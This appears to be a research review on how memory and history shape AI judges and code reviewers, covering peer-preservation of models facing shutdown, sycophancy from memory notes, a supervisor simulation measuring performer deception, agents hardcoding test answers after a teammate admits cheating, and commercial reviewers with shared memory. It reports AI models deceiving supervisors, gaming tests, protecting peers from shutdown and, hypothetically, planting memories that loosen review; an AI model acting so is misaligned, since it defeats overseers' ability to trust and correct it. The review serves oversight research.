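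However, the judges may not have been trying to protect the other model. Perhaps any mention of high stakes makes them less willing to say "unsafe". The prospect of release to millions of people should have made a careful judge stricter, but it lowered the share by 4.0 to 9.8 points. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, also called fewer harmless responses unsafe after the threat of shutdown (7.3% instead of 10.0%), which is an improvement. The shifts are small, so a threat of this kind probably does not explain all of the protection that Potter and colleagues found, but the tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

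The two kinds of leniency also differ in how clearly they show in the judge's written reasoning. Gupta and colleagues searched the reasoning of one judge, a version of DeepSeek-R1, for references to the consequences and found none in 4,560 judgments. In the replication of the peer experiment, nearly all of the transcripts in which Kimi K2.5 protected its peer showed that it had recognized a conflict with its instructions and justified its choice. Reading a reviewer's reasoning may therefore reveal a decision to protect a peer but miss slight leniency in doubtful cases.

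Another limitation is that the critics never played the trust games. This matters less than it would in an experiment on people, because a model with persistent memory also has access to its past only through text. But the researchers wrote the summary, and they included a score and phrases such as "values fairness and long-term relationship", which a model might treat as a hint about how the story is supposed to continue. A working reviewer's notes would be messier, would mostly concern the work, and would rarely contain a trust score. The reviewer would often have written them itself, which could matter if models respond differently to their own output, as Khullar and colleagues found for code.

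The follow-up paper, *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, also includes a more neutral memory. It lists subjects the two agents have chatted about, including monsoons, map projections and dead languages, but doesn't rate or praise the peer. Comparing critics that read this list with critics that have no memory of the peer could show whether mere acquaintance affects their behaviour. Comparing them with critics that read the high trust score could show what further effect goodwill has.

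A high score could also work as a reputation, which doesn't require any past dealings. *Justice in Judgment* (2025) had language models review scientific papers and varied the information about the authors. The models had no history with these authors, but they gave higher ratings to papers by senior researchers and by authors with long publication lists, sometimes enough to turn a rejection into an acceptance. Kwak would call this status. Showing the judge an agent's success rate along with its submission could have the same effect.

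Potter and colleagues do not know why the models protect their peers. Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter that presented their results, describes "peer-preservation" as a label for the behaviour, without claiming that the models are conscious or have genuine intent. According to Kahn, the possible explanations include role-play, patterns copied from training data, and an idea of harm that safety training has made too broad. The last would fit the finding that the models also protect bad peers and human employees. Role-play would fit the effect of the relationship, since characters in stories tend to stand by their friends.

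Berkeley RDI also warns that persistent memory could strengthen the behaviour as relationships between agents build up. That is possible, but all three summaries describe 47 rounds over four weeks, so comparing them shows the effect of a better history but can't test the effect of a longer one.

To test for ordinary leniency, an experimenter could give several copies of a reviewer the same flawed code change, with only a revision at stake rather than a shutdown. All the copies would have the same technical notes, but some would also read that the agent had been pleasant to work with, and others that it had been difficult. If the first group missed or excused the fault more often, the cause would be the relationship. Telling half of each group that the agent could be shut down would show whether danger to the agent increases the difference.

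### Assistants that remember their users

There is more evidence about how memory affects a model's sycophancy towards its users, meaning its tendency to agree with or favour them beyond what the facts support.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) used real chat histories instead of ones written by researchers. Over about two weeks, 38 American students asked a chatbot their everyday questions, an average of 90 each. The researchers then gave these histories to five models and asked for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it did not even hint that the user had done something wrong.

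With no history, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave such answers 30% of the time. Adding a short profile of the user, distilled from the conversations, raised that by about 45 percentage points. The increase was 33 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini. The full conversations added only 12, 2 and 4 points for these three models, respectively. For Llama 4 Scout, the conversations added 25 points and the profile made no significant difference. Neither changed GPT-5.1's answers significantly.

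Getting to know the user may not fully explain why models became more agreeable. Some models also became more sycophantic after reading conversations unrelated to the user, with increases of 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the two models on which the researchers had ratings, agreement did not depend significantly on how well the model understood the user's personality. Unlike the conversations, the profiles also came with an instruction to personalize the answer, and Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may have mattered more than the information about the user.

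A study without such an instruction supports that suggestion. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, gave nine models invented descriptions of a user's age, education, personality and similar traits, without saying how to use them. When the models judged moral conflicts from the same Reddit community, they became warmer and more tentative but no more likely to excuse the user. The two studies measured agreement differently and used different information, which could also explain the contrast.

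Kelley and Riedl also found that the effect of giving a model a description of the user depends on the model's role. The description made the model more likely to question how the user saw the problem when it gave personal advice, but more open to the user's position when it debated. In one ten-round debate experiment, a model gave up its position more often when its opponent argued from personal experience, though the arguments also differed. A reviewer should behave more like the adviser, but instructions that present the reviewed agent as a teammate could make the reviewer behave more like the debater.

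### What gets lost when a memory is made

A memory profile leaves out most of the conversation it comes from. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) examined how this affects a model's accuracy. Its benchmark, MIST, draws on 398 science and medicine questions and 200 moral dilemmas that each have a widely accepted answer. For each question or dilemma, language models wrote a short conversation in which a user expresses a mistaken view that points to a wrong answer. In one example, the user thinks that adenine pairs with uracil in DNA, and the assistant explains that it pairs with thymine.

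The researchers then asked the original question. Some models could see the whole conversation. Others got only the notes that one of three commercial memory systems, Mem0, MemOS and Zep, had extracted from it. The main measure was how often a model gave the user's wrong answer to a question that it had answered correctly without any history. These are the results for the moral dilemmas:

| Model | Whole conversation | Mem0 notes | MemOS notes | Zep notes |
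|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 41.0% | 34.6% | 17.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.6% | 40.2% | 22.3% | 15.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 6.4% | 55.3% | 47.9% | 21.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 16.2% | 69.8% | 61.1% | 31.8% |
| MiniMax 2.5 | 9.1% | 46.7% | 30.6% | 17.3% |

The effect was much weaker for science and medicine. The models adopted the user's mistake in 1.5% to 5.7% of cases when they had the whole conversation, and in at most 14.4% when they had notes. Notes led to more mistakes than the conversation in all but one of the 15 comparisons. A model can check a claim about DNA against what it already knows, but it may treat a note about the user's moral views as a preference to respect.

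Bensal and colleagues attribute the harm mainly to the extraction step, which tends to keep the user's claim and drop the assistant's correction. Length does not explain the harm, because the notes were far shorter than the conversations. For the moral dilemmas, Mem0 supplied an average of 1.3 notes, or about 47 tokens.

The researchers tested this by combining different histories with different instructions. With minimal instructions, GPT-5.2 adopted the user's moral view in 12.6% of cases when it saw the conversation and 27.7% when it saw the notes. When they presented the whole conversation the way they normally presented memories, the rate rose from 12.6% to 21.4%. Labelling a text as memory may make a model rely on it more, even if the text leaves nothing out.

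The memory systems differed in how much of the assistant's side of the conversation they kept. The researchers compared conversations in which the assistant agreed with the user's moral view with others in which it firmly objected. Mem0's notes mostly left out the objection, and GPT-5.2 later adopted the view almost as often after an objection (42.1%) as after agreement (43.7%). With Zep's notes, the rate was 15.7% after an objection and 24.8% after agreement. When the user admitted the mistake after the objection, Mem0's notes recorded the change of mind, and the rate fell to 6.9%.

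### From pleasing a user to judging an agent

Researchers often trace sycophancy to training on human preferences, because people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. The agents that an AI reviewer assesses do not normally rate its answers, so it is less likely to have learned to please them. The replication of the peer experiment provides weak evidence that peer protection has a different origin. The researchers measured protection in OLMo 3 7B, a small open model, at three stages of training. The combined rate was 16.3 points before preference training, 17.5 after it and 15.1 in the finished model. Preference training changed how the model protected peers but hardly changed the combined rate. Results from one small model can't settle the question, and its earlier training data may already have contained agreeable answers.

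The problem with extracted notes applies more readily to AI reviewers, because it does not depend on sycophancy. Many setups pass the agent's work to the reviewer in the user's message, so a memory system built for chatbots would treat the agent's claims as the user's. Suppose a coding agent says a change needs no test because another test covers the same function. The reviewer disagrees and blocks the change. If the system saves the claim and drops the objection, the reviewer will later read that the function already has a test, with no sign that it rejected this argument.

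If the pattern in MIST holds for reviewers, a reviewer's note would be more accurate after an agent concedes the point than after it keeps insisting. Stubborn agents would then have an advantage in later reviews, even when they lost the original argument. This would not require any goodwill between the agent and the reviewer, so a test of their relationship alone would miss it.

A reviewer that keeps its own notes could make the same mistake without a separate memory system. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) uses the term persistent sycophancy for cases where an assistant accepts a user's claim, writes it down, and relies on it in a later chat where the original conversation is no longer visible. A reviewer that had recorded a false claim this way could judge later cases wrongly even if it applied the rules correctly and no more leniently than usual, because it would be relying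 on a false fact.

Notes about an agent's abilities are a less obvious risk. *PersistBench* (2026) tests how models use long-term memories. In some of its cases, the memory describes the user as an expert, and the model may defer to the user's views on an objective question. "This agent is reliable on database work" is a similar note. Unlike a score from a trust game, it could be relevant to the next database change, so it is harder to say how much deference would be too much.

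Notes can also improve a model's answers. When the simulated user in MIST was right, GPT-5.2 corrected about 87% of the moral answers it had got wrong on its own if it was given notes from Mem0 and MemOS, compared with 72% if it was given the whole conversation. These percentages are imprecise because GPT-5.2 had got only about ten of the 200 dilemmas wrong, but they suggest that it followed the notes whether they were right or wrong. A reviewer that follows its notes in this way would benefit from an accurate record of a coding agent's past bugs, but it would just as readily accept the agent's excuses if the memory system had kept them.

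## Simulations of repeated interaction and tolerated violations

In most experiments on judges, researchers wrote the history in advance, so nothing the judge did could change it. In real use, a reviewer's decisions affect the history it sees later, so a small bias could grow from one episode to the next or correct itself. Simulations in which models interact over many rounds can capture this feedback, though most study partners or rivals rather than a reviewer and the agent it reviews.

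### A supervisor that keeps score

In *LH-DECEPTION*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a simulation with a supervisor that has memory. A model called the performer works through 14 tasks for a fictional start-up, from studying the market to planning the launch, and the later tasks build on the earlier ones. The supervisor, GPT-5-mini, reads each attempt and gives feedback, and the performer gets up to three attempts per task. In about half the tasks, an event puts the performer under pressure, such as investors threatening to withdraw $500,000 unless they get a report within two weeks.

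The supervisor's memory holds the last seven exchanges word for word and summaries of the earlier ones. The supervisor also keeps three scores between −1 and 1, which all start at 0: trust in the performer's honesty, satisfaction with the current work, and comfort with the working relationship. After each attempt it updates them:

new scores = *J*(task, event, attempt, old scores, memory)

*J* is the supervising model itself rather than a fixed formula. It reads a definition of each score, reasons in writing, and produces three new scores. A task is complete once satisfaction reaches 0.2.

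After the last task, a separate auditor, GPT-5, read the whole transcript and decided which exchanges were deceptive. It counted invented facts, concealed information and evasive answers. Three people labelled 155 of the same exchanges, and the auditor agreed with them fairly well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.73, where 0 means agreement by chance and 1 perfect agreement). Xu and colleagues ran the simulation 20 times with each of 11 performers:

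| Performer | Deceptive exchanges | Average trust | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 21% | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25% | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4 | 30% | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| o4-mini | 31% | 0.06 | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 34% | −0.21 | 0.16 |
| o3 | 41% | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-235B | 58% | −0.27 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 64% | −0.75 | −0.18 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 65% | −0.68 | −0.12 |
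| gpt-oss-120b | 76% | −0.18 | 0.31 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 79% | −0.90 | −0.43 |

More deceptive performers generally earned less trust, with a correlation of about −0.8 across the 11 averages. But the supervisor trusted OpenAI's o3 more than Claude Sonnet 4, even though o3 deceived it about twice as often. It also trusted gpt-oss-120b slightly more than DeepSeek V3.1, even though gpt-oss-120b deceived it more than twice as often.

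The supervisor's trust followed its satisfaction much more closely than it followed deception, and ranking the performers by trust gives almost the same order as ranking them by satisfaction. Good work may have made the supervisor less suspicious, but the two scores would have moved together anyway, because the supervisor was instructed to lower both when it caught a deception and was allowed to treat consistently poor work as a reason for distrust.

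Because these averages compare different models, they can't show whether trust made the supervisor miss any particular lie. A performer that earned a lot of trust may have lied less, or lied more skilfully. To find out, an experimenter would have to show the same false claim to a supervisor that trusts the performer and to one that doesn't.

The supervisor's instructions would also interfere with such a test. The supervisor was not to be lenient towards repeated misrepresentation, or to let low trust from the past affect its satisfaction with new work in which it found no deception. Satisfaction decides whether a task passes, so the second instruction partly removes the effect of an agent's record on the next approval, and accumulated trust depends on that effect.

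### Longer memory, less cooperation

*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that AI models often cooperated less when they could see more of their shared history. Copies of the same model played one of four games, including the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. After every round there was a 99% chance of another round with the same players, up to a maximum of 500, and the players knew this. The experimenters varied how many past rounds the players could see, from none to 80.

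Cooperation fell with a longer history in 18 of the 28 combinations of seven models and four games, though sometimes only slightly. The drop was clear for OpenAI's small open model GPT-OSS-20B in the prisoner's dilemma. It cooperated 47% of the time when shown no history and 99% when shown one past round, but 36% with five rounds and 21% with 80. Mistral 7B's drop was small, from 38% to 35% in a game about trust. In the other ten combinations cooperation stayed high, mostly above 95%.

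The content of the history mattered more than its length. In one test, players could see 80 rounds, but the researchers had replaced all except the latest two with invented records of mutual cooperation. This restored much of the lost cooperation in all five models tested. With the real records, a single betrayal stayed visible for up to 80 rounds and could provoke retaliation that also stayed visible. When a player with 80 rounds of memory played against one with two, the player with the longer memory cooperated less, by 28 percentage points for Llama 4 Scout.

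Models often cooperated less when they reasoned in writing before each move. In the most extreme case, Llama 3.3 70B always cooperated when it answered immediately, but only 6.9% of the time when it reasoned first. The models' reasoning often listed past betrayals, which may have made retaliation easier to justify.

The effect of memory often kept growing between 5 and 80 rounds, whereas in the yes-or-no experiment a judge that saw 50 earlier verdicts behaved much like one that saw 5. One likely reason is that the players' history consisted of their own moves, so each betrayal went into the record and made the next more likely. A reviewer that stores its own verdicts creates a similar loop, so experiments with fixed histories may underestimate how far its standards could move.

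The direction in which they would move is harder to predict. A reviewer that remembers every early fault might hold it against an agent long after the agent has improved. Long memories could also make it harder for a reviewer and an agent to keep exchanging favours, since one lapse might end the exchange. But most of a reviewer's log is likely to consist of uneventful approvals, so it would resemble the doctored histories more than the real ones. If the pattern carried over, a long, clean log would make the reviewer more accommodating. All seven models were open-weight and well behind today's best, so stronger models might react differently.

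### Knowing who the saboteur is

A reviewer's memory is useful only if the reviewer acts on it. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) examined this in a series of negotiations. Five models negotiate five issues in a project, such as its budget and location. Each has private scores for the possible terms and a minimum total it should insist on. A deal needs four of the five votes. One model secretly tries to make every negotiation fail, but has to make its objections sound reasonable.

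The same parties meet for 20 negotiations. They carry nothing from one to the next except a trust score between 0 and 1 for each of the others. The researchers compared three ways of setting the scores. In one, the model scores the others against a fixed list of behaviours, and in another it chooses its own criteria. The third is close to the Beta calculation of an agent's violation rate earlier in this report. The model counts good and bad signs in each party's behaviour, and a program combines them:

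trust = (good signs + 1)/(good signs + bad signs + 2)

Older signs gradually lose weight, and the program scales the counts so that one eventful negotiation can't dominate.

Most of the analysis concerns Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. By the fifth meeting in the main set of negotiations, the honest parties gave the saboteur their lowest score in 82.5% to 100% of assessments. But the scores alone did not significantly increase the number of deals. Every negotiation had at least one deal that all the honest parties could accept, yet Grok's parties reached agreement in 41.5% of negotiations without scores and in 41% to 46.5% with them.

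When the researchers also explained how to use the scores in proposals and votes, Grok's agreement rate was 9 to 23 points higher than without scores. Gemini's rate rose less, and the increase was not significant in the main set. Random scores with the same explanation had no significant effect on either model, so the improvement depended on accurate scores as well as the explanation.

Many negotiations failed because one honest party held out for better terms and joined the saboteur in voting against an acceptable deal. That party had usually identified the saboteur, but it recognized in only 0.8% of these cases that the saboteur's rejection made its own vote decisive. A code reviewer could make the same kind of mistake if it has a note that an agent's test summaries have been wrong twice, but still accepts the next one because it had no instruction to run the tests itself.

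The scores did change how the parties judged each other's proposals. Without scores, voters discussed the proposer's credibility in about 2% of votes. With scores, Grok did so in more than 90% and Gemini in 20% to 63%. Voters accepted 46% to 58% of offers that met their minimum when they trusted the proposer, and 19% to 42% when they distrusted it. The offers also differed, so this gap doesn't measure the effect of trust alone. Trust never led a voter to accept an offer below its minimum. Earlier verdicts similarly influenced judges of code in doubtful cases, but hardly at all in clear ones.

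When Grok chose its own criteria and had no advice on using the scores, its trust in all the agents also grew, and the saboteur's score rose from 0.5 to 0.62. With the counting method, the saboteur's score stayed near 0.5 because the models reported few bad signs about it. A reviewer that doesn't compare an agent's score with other agents' scores could therefore miss a persistent saboteur.

### Reputations and whom to consult

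In the negotiations, a party's past behaviour was good evidence of its aims, which never changed. Ellawela (2026), in *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, studied a case where past behaviour is a much poorer guide. GPT-5.1 agents played Avalon, a game in which a good majority tries to complete missions and a hidden evil minority tries to sabotage them. Players take turns proposing a team for each mission, and the group votes on the proposal. After each game, the agents learn everyone's true role and then write notes about one another for the next game.

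The game assigns new roles at random each time, so a player's good reputation does not predict which side that player will be on next. Reputation still seems to have mattered in a series of 50 games with the same five players. Ellawela measured reputation by how often the notes used words such as "trustworthy" and "reliable". The two players with the best reputations after 20 games got 46% more places on missions in the remaining games than the two with the worst.

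This is only a correlation among four players. The popular pair may have been on the good side more often in the later games, or may have played well. Swapping the names in the notes would show whether reputation itself was the cause.

The evil players sometimes exploited trust by letting early missions succeed and sabotaging later ones, much like the patient agent in the reputation model. They did so in 9 of the 12 games where the agents had a medium or high reasoning budget, and in 27 of 76 comparable five-player games with a low budget. Twelve games are too few for a firm conclusion, but a more capable agent may well be better at waiting for its reviewer to relax.

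Memory also made the players more wary. In game 35, one of them warned the others that "anchoring off past games can be a trap" if a trusted player had turned evil this time. Another suggested a new pair instead of reusing the trusted ones. A reviewer's notes could likewise include a reminder not to rely on the agent's record. But these players had an unusually good reason to write one, because they had seen trusted players turn out to be evil.

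Memory can also affect where an agent looks for information. In an experiment from *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult* (Chu, Joseph and colleagues, 2026), six agents answered general-knowledge questions. Two had passages containing the evidence they needed, and the other four had irrelevant passages. None of the agents knew which of them had the evidence. After a first attempt, each agent went through three rounds of reading one other agent's answer and revising its own. A program chose whose answer each agent read, based on how useful each agent's previous answers had been.

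Agents more often consulted another agent that had evidence when the program started with statistics saved from 40 earlier questions than when it started with none. The increase was 4.9 percentage points for Qwen3-32B and 4.1 for Gemma 4 31B. Accuracy did not detectably improve. On a 100-point scale of how much of the correct answer an agent gave, the change was −1.3 points for Qwen (95% interval −3.2 to +0.6) and +0.2 for Gemma (−0.6 to +1.0).

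This memory consists of numbers inside the program that the models never read, so the experiment does not test how a stored note affects a model's judgment. The experiment is relevant to how a reviewer chooses what to check. Notes on where past faults occurred could improve that choice without improving the reviewer's verdicts, if the reviewer misreads what it finds. The program also received feedback after each revision on how close the answer was to the correct one. Reviewers often lack such feedback.

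### A small lapse, then a larger one

In none of these studies does a reviewer with memory see a series of gradually worse violations, so the moving-standard model remains untested. The closest example is a single case from Xu and colleagues' simulation. In one task, the performer, Qwen3-235B, cited company documents from earlier tasks without saying where they came from. The supervisor did not regard this as deception and approved the work warmly. In the next task, the performer wrote that 33% of lost customers had left for a particular reason, and cited a file that does not contain that figure.

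Xu and colleagues call this a "chain of deception", in which an agent drifts away from its constraints and eventually invents facts unless the supervisor corrects it. The case fits that description, but one case can't show that the approval caused the agent to invent facts. The second task also brought new pressure, because the company's board was demanding proof that the product was ready for large customers. In another case, the supervisor objected, twice telling Gemini 2.5 Pro to say which task its older documents came from, but Gemini went on citing them incorrectly while claiming to have "internalized" the requirements.

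In both cases, the performer drifts. To test whether the supervisor drifts too, researchers could replace the performer with a script whose citations get slightly worse from task to task, and run the supervisor with and without its memory. They would have to remove the instruction against leniency, or at least keep it the same in both conditions.

Two other experiments each cover part of how a violation becomes normal.

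### A teammate who cheats

In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) tested whether a single message from a teammate could lead AI agents to describe a violation as ordinary practice, as people do in normalized deviance.

They gave short coding tasks to 1,260 agents in teams of three. Each task had five tests, one of which contradicted the written instructions. For example, the instructions asked for the normal calendar rule for leap years, but one test expected 1900 to be a leap year, which it wasn't. An agent could pass all five tests only by cheating, either by changing the test or by writing the wrong answer into the code for that one case. To add pressure, the instructions also told the agent that it had already failed three times and that the team leader had criticized it.

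A fourth teammate, whose messages the researchers had written, then admitted to cheating and added that "everyone does it", reported that it had left the faulty test failing and explained why, or stayed silent. The agents cheated in 66.2% of cases after the admission, 62.9% after silence and 55.7% after the honest report.

The models differed widely, which the averages don't show. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash almost always did, so the message could barely affect these four. It strongly affected DeepSeek V4 Pro, which cheated in 98% of cases after the admission, 78% after silence and 45% after the honest report. Kimi K3 cheated slightly less after the admission than after silence. Timing also seems to have mattered, since most GPT agents had written the wrong answer into their code before the teammate posted anything, and none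 of them read the message.

Among the agents that cheated, 13.7% described cheating as normal or common practice after the teammate's admission, compared with 3.4% after silence. They often presented it as a rule of the team. One wrote that "the team norm is to hardcode for broken suites", although only one teammate had said anything like this. The two AI judges that coded these statements agreed only moderately, but a human coder who didn't know the conditions found a similar difference in a sample.

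Since the admission also led more agents to cheat, the two groups of cheaters are not quite comparable. For DeepSeek, this difference can't explain the result. After the admission, 59 of its 60 agents cheated and 21 of those called it normal. After silence, 47 cheated and one called it normal. Even if all 12 additional cheaters called it normal, nine others also did, compared with one after silence.

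These agents reached the last stage of normalized deviance without going through the earlier ones. They accepted a violation as normal because a teammate said it was, with no record of earlier violations being harmless. If one reviewer writes "we always waive this test for small changes" in shared notes, the next may likewise treat this as the team's rule. But a reviewer has less reason to accept the excuse, because it isn't trying to get its own code past a broken test.

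The honest report reduced cheating by more than the admission increased it, partly because cheating was already common and had less room to rise than to fall. The honest report may also have shown the agents that the team would accept a failing test with an explanation. A stored example of a reviewer that refused a shortcut and explained why might help later reviewers in the same way.

### Lessons from good and bad luck

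Normalized deviance also depends on luck, because people treat a good outcome as a reason to repeat the risk. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested whether a language model that writes down lessons from its work makes the same mistake.

The study used 256 invented routine jobs, such as exporting sales records. Each job could be done with either of two tools, and a log showed each tool's reliability. In one example, the first tool had succeeded in 202 of 240 runs and the second in 145. The researcher scripted a previous run in which an agent used the better or the worse tool and succeeded or failed by chance. A model wrote a lesson from that run. A fresh session of the same model then read the log, the previous result and the lesson, and chose a tool for the next run. Eleven models gave about 90,000 answers in total.

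A lucky success with the worse tool, the case that resembles normalized deviance, had almost no effect. Models chose the worse tool again in 0.4% of cases after reading the lesson from that success and in 0.3% after reading an irrelevant note. On the study's main measure, which also accounts for how the models responded after a failure, the effect was 0.2 percentage points (95% interval −0.1 to 0.5).

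Bad luck had a much larger effect. After a chance failure of the better tool, the models switched to the worse one in 11.6% of cases when they read the lesson from the failure, compared with 0.4% when they read an irrelevant note. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never switched, and Opus described a single failure as "expected variance" in one of its lessons. Qwen 3.8 Max switched in 39.1% of cases. The effect was much smaller when the job's log included a statement that failures were independent, so some models may have treated the failure as a possible sign that the better tool was broken, which is reasonable without such a statement.

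The result for good luck is mildly reassuring, but the experiment was easy. The models could see from the log that the worse tool often failed. A reviewer that approves a change without a test has no such log and usually doesn't know how often missing tests lead to trouble. The models also read one lesson from one success, whereas NASA had a long run of safe flights. And choosing the less reliable tool broke no rule, so the experiment couldn't show whether success erodes a standard.

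The result for bad luck suggests another way a reviewer could become less careful. Suppose the test server crashes by chance while the reviewer is running the full set of tests on a change. If the reviewer records that the full tests are unreliable and a quick read is safer, it may check less from then on, even though no violation has ever gone unpunished. The study did not involve reviewing, but in three of the lessons printed in the paper, the model had recommended switching tools after an error, and the later session applied that advice before any new error had occurred.

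Changing the instructions for writing lessons reduced the problem. Nakayashiki first used instructions from an existing memory system, which ask the model to work out why a run failed and how to prevent a repeat. Adding a request to judge the decision by what the agent knew beforehand lowered the rate of switching from 11.6% to 7.5%. Using one neutral instruction for both successes and failures, and allowing the model to write that nothing needed to change, lowered it to 3.1%. Neither change helped every model, and Mistral Large 4 switched about as often as before. All the failures in the study were harmless accidents, so it is unclear whether a model with these instructions would still learn from a failure that revealed a real fault.

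## AI reviewers with memory already in use

Several companies sell code reviewers that keep notes between pull requests. According to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, Copilot now performs more than one in five code reviews on the site.

GitHub's *Copilot code review* (August 2026) announced that Copilot can automatically give full reviews to pull requests from its own coding agent, which previously got only limited ones. A few days later, GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) introduced an option to count Copilot's approval towards the approvals a change needs. The option is off by default, administrators can limit it to certain files, and any new commit cancels an approval. If a team turns on all these features, one Copilot agent can write a change and another can approve it, with both drawing on the same memory.

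### What Copilot remembers

GitHub's *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot* explains the memory with an example. A developer updates a version number in three files at once. Copilot, reviewing the change, infers that the three must always match and saves an entry with four fields:

- a subject, "API version synchronization"
- the fact that the version must match in the client library, the server code and the documentation
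- citations, which give the file and line number of each of the three places
- a reason, that a mismatch can break the connection between programs or cause subtle bugs

If somebody later updates only one of the files, Copilot can point out the other two.

At the start of a session, the software adds the repository's most recent memories to the model's prompt. The prompt instructs the model to read the lines of code a memory cites before relying on it. If the code contradicts the memory, or the lines no longer exist, the prompt encourages the model to save a corrected version. If the memory is still accurate and proves useful, the model can save it again with a new date.

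When GitHub released Copilot Memory as a public preview in January 2026, memories expired after 28 days. According to GitHub's *About GitHub Copilot Memory*, Copilot now deletes a memory that goes unused for 28 days, and the timer may restart whenever Copilot validates and uses it. A fact that comes up every few weeks can therefore last indefinitely, but a warning about a job that runs once a year will probably be deleted before anyone needs it.

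Copilot's memory holds facts about a repository, such as its conventions, build commands and project rules. Copilot also stores users' personal preferences, but doesn't apply them in code review. Neither category is meant for a note like "this agent's last forty-nine changes were sound", so the design gives Copilot little way to build up trust in a particular agent.

The reviewer's standard could still change, because the coding agent it reviews writes to the same pool of memories that the reviewer uses. GitHub presents this sharing as an advantage, since the coding agent can follow a logging convention that the reviewer discovered when it works on its next task.

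Suppose the coding agent has made several small changes without tests. It saves as a "fact" that small changes in this project don't need tests, and cites three files that have none. The reviewer opens the files, finds no tests, and accepts the memory as accurate, but it can't tell from the citations whether anyone decided that tests weren't needed. Each further omission it accepts would give the agent another file to cite, much as each safe shuttle flight gave NASA another reason to accept the damaged seals. A written rule that requires tests should help, and so should a repository owner who reads the memories and deletes the bad ones.

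### How GitHub tested the memory

GitHub planted false memories in repositories to see whether they would mislead its agents. In every test case, the agents checked the citations, noticed the contradiction and corrected the entry. GitHub doesn't report how many cases there were. The planted facts were fairly easy to catch, because they contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or nonexistent lines. The invented memory about tests would be harder to catch, because it is consistent with the code.

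This evidence doesn't support the promise in GitHub's *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* that stale or inaccurate context is "never used", because the check depends on a model following an instruction, and models don't always follow instructions.

For its main evaluation of the reviewer, GitHub first had agents fill the memory by working through older tasks in each repository. It included a large share of memories from abandoned work to make the pool as unreliable as a bad one in real use. With memory, the reviewer's precision (the share of its comments that are correct) rose by 3% and its recall (the share of real problems it finds) rose by 4%. GitHub doesn't give the starting values or explain how it decided which comments were correct.

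The gain in recall matters most here. A reviewer that had grown lax would find fewer problems, so on average, memories of this kind did not make the reviewer lax. The test is weaker evidence about the effect after a year of use, when many of the memories may come from changes that the reviewer itself let through.

GitHub also ran experiments on live users. Developers merged 90% of the coding agent's pull requests when it had memory and 83% when it didn't. Feedback on the reviewer's comments was positive 77% of the time with memory and 75% without. GitHub calls these increases of 7% and 2%, but they are differences in percentage points. It reports a p-value below 0.00001 for both, so chance alone would very rarely produce differences this large. It doesn't give the sample sizes, but a two-point difference would need roughly 18,000 rated comments in each group to reach that p-value, assuming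 the ratings were independent.

The differences are therefore probably real, but they don't show that the reviews became more accurate. A reviewer could earn more positive feedback by no longer raising correct but unwelcome points. The merge rate concerns the coding agent and would rise if the agent wrote better code or if reviewers became easier to satisfy.

### How a dismissed warning becomes a rule

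Other reviewers learn mainly from developers' objections. CodeRabbit's *Learnings*, the documentation of a competing reviewer, follows one objection from start to finish.

The reviewer reads a change to login software and suggests nested try-catch blocks, a way of intercepting errors, to handle different kinds of error more thoroughly. A developer replies that nested blocks make faults harder to trace once the software is running. The team prefers to stop early and return a specific error code, which its monitoring tools can track. The reviewer agrees, thanks the developer and saves a rule to prefer early returns with specific error codes over nested try-catch blocks in this part of the code. It stores the rule with the file name, the pull request number and the developer's username, and mentions the new rule in its reply.

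On CodeRabbit's hosted service, the rule applies only to that pull request until the change is merged. After that, it can influence reviews throughout the repository. If the company's code is private, the default setting also applies the rule to the company's other repositories wherever it seems relevant. Administrators can set a delay of up to 30 days to approve or reject such rules, but the default is no delay. A delayed rule takes effect when the time runs out unless an administrator has rejected it.

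The developer in the example gave a good reason and an alternative, so the reviewer was probably right to back down. But the saved rule leaves out the original concern that the code should handle different kinds of error. Early returns can do this too, if someone writes one for each error.

Suppose that six months later, a coding agent submits a login change that returns early for a wrong password but does nothing if the database is unavailable. A reviewer that reads the rule as a style preference would still report the gap, but one that reads it as "don't ask for more error handling here" would let the change through, even though the team never decided to drop the requirement. The memory systems that Bensal and colleagues tested similarly lost information by keeping the user's claim and dropping the assistant's objection.

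Bugbot, a reviewer from the coding-tool company Cursor, can create rules without being asked. According to Zhao's *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*, it uses three signals: downvotes on its comments, replies that explain what was wrong with them, and human reviewers' comments about problems it missed. It turns these into candidate rules and evaluates them on new pull requests. A candidate with enough support becomes active, and Bugbot can switch off an active rule that keeps drawing negative feedback. By the time of the announcement, more than 110,000 repositories had turned this feature on but had produced only about 44,000 rules, so most had none.

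### False alarms and lost standards

AI reviewers need a way to stop repeating warnings that users have already dismissed. In *Bugbot should filter out previously resolved/dismissed issues*, a post on Cursor's forum, a user complains that Bugbot flagged essentially the same pattern ten times in one file. Each warning was about code that updated a status before an operation that could fail. The user had already dismissed the issue because the failure couldn't happen there. Developers who get many such warnings may stop reading any of them, so removing false alarms can lead them to fix more real faults.

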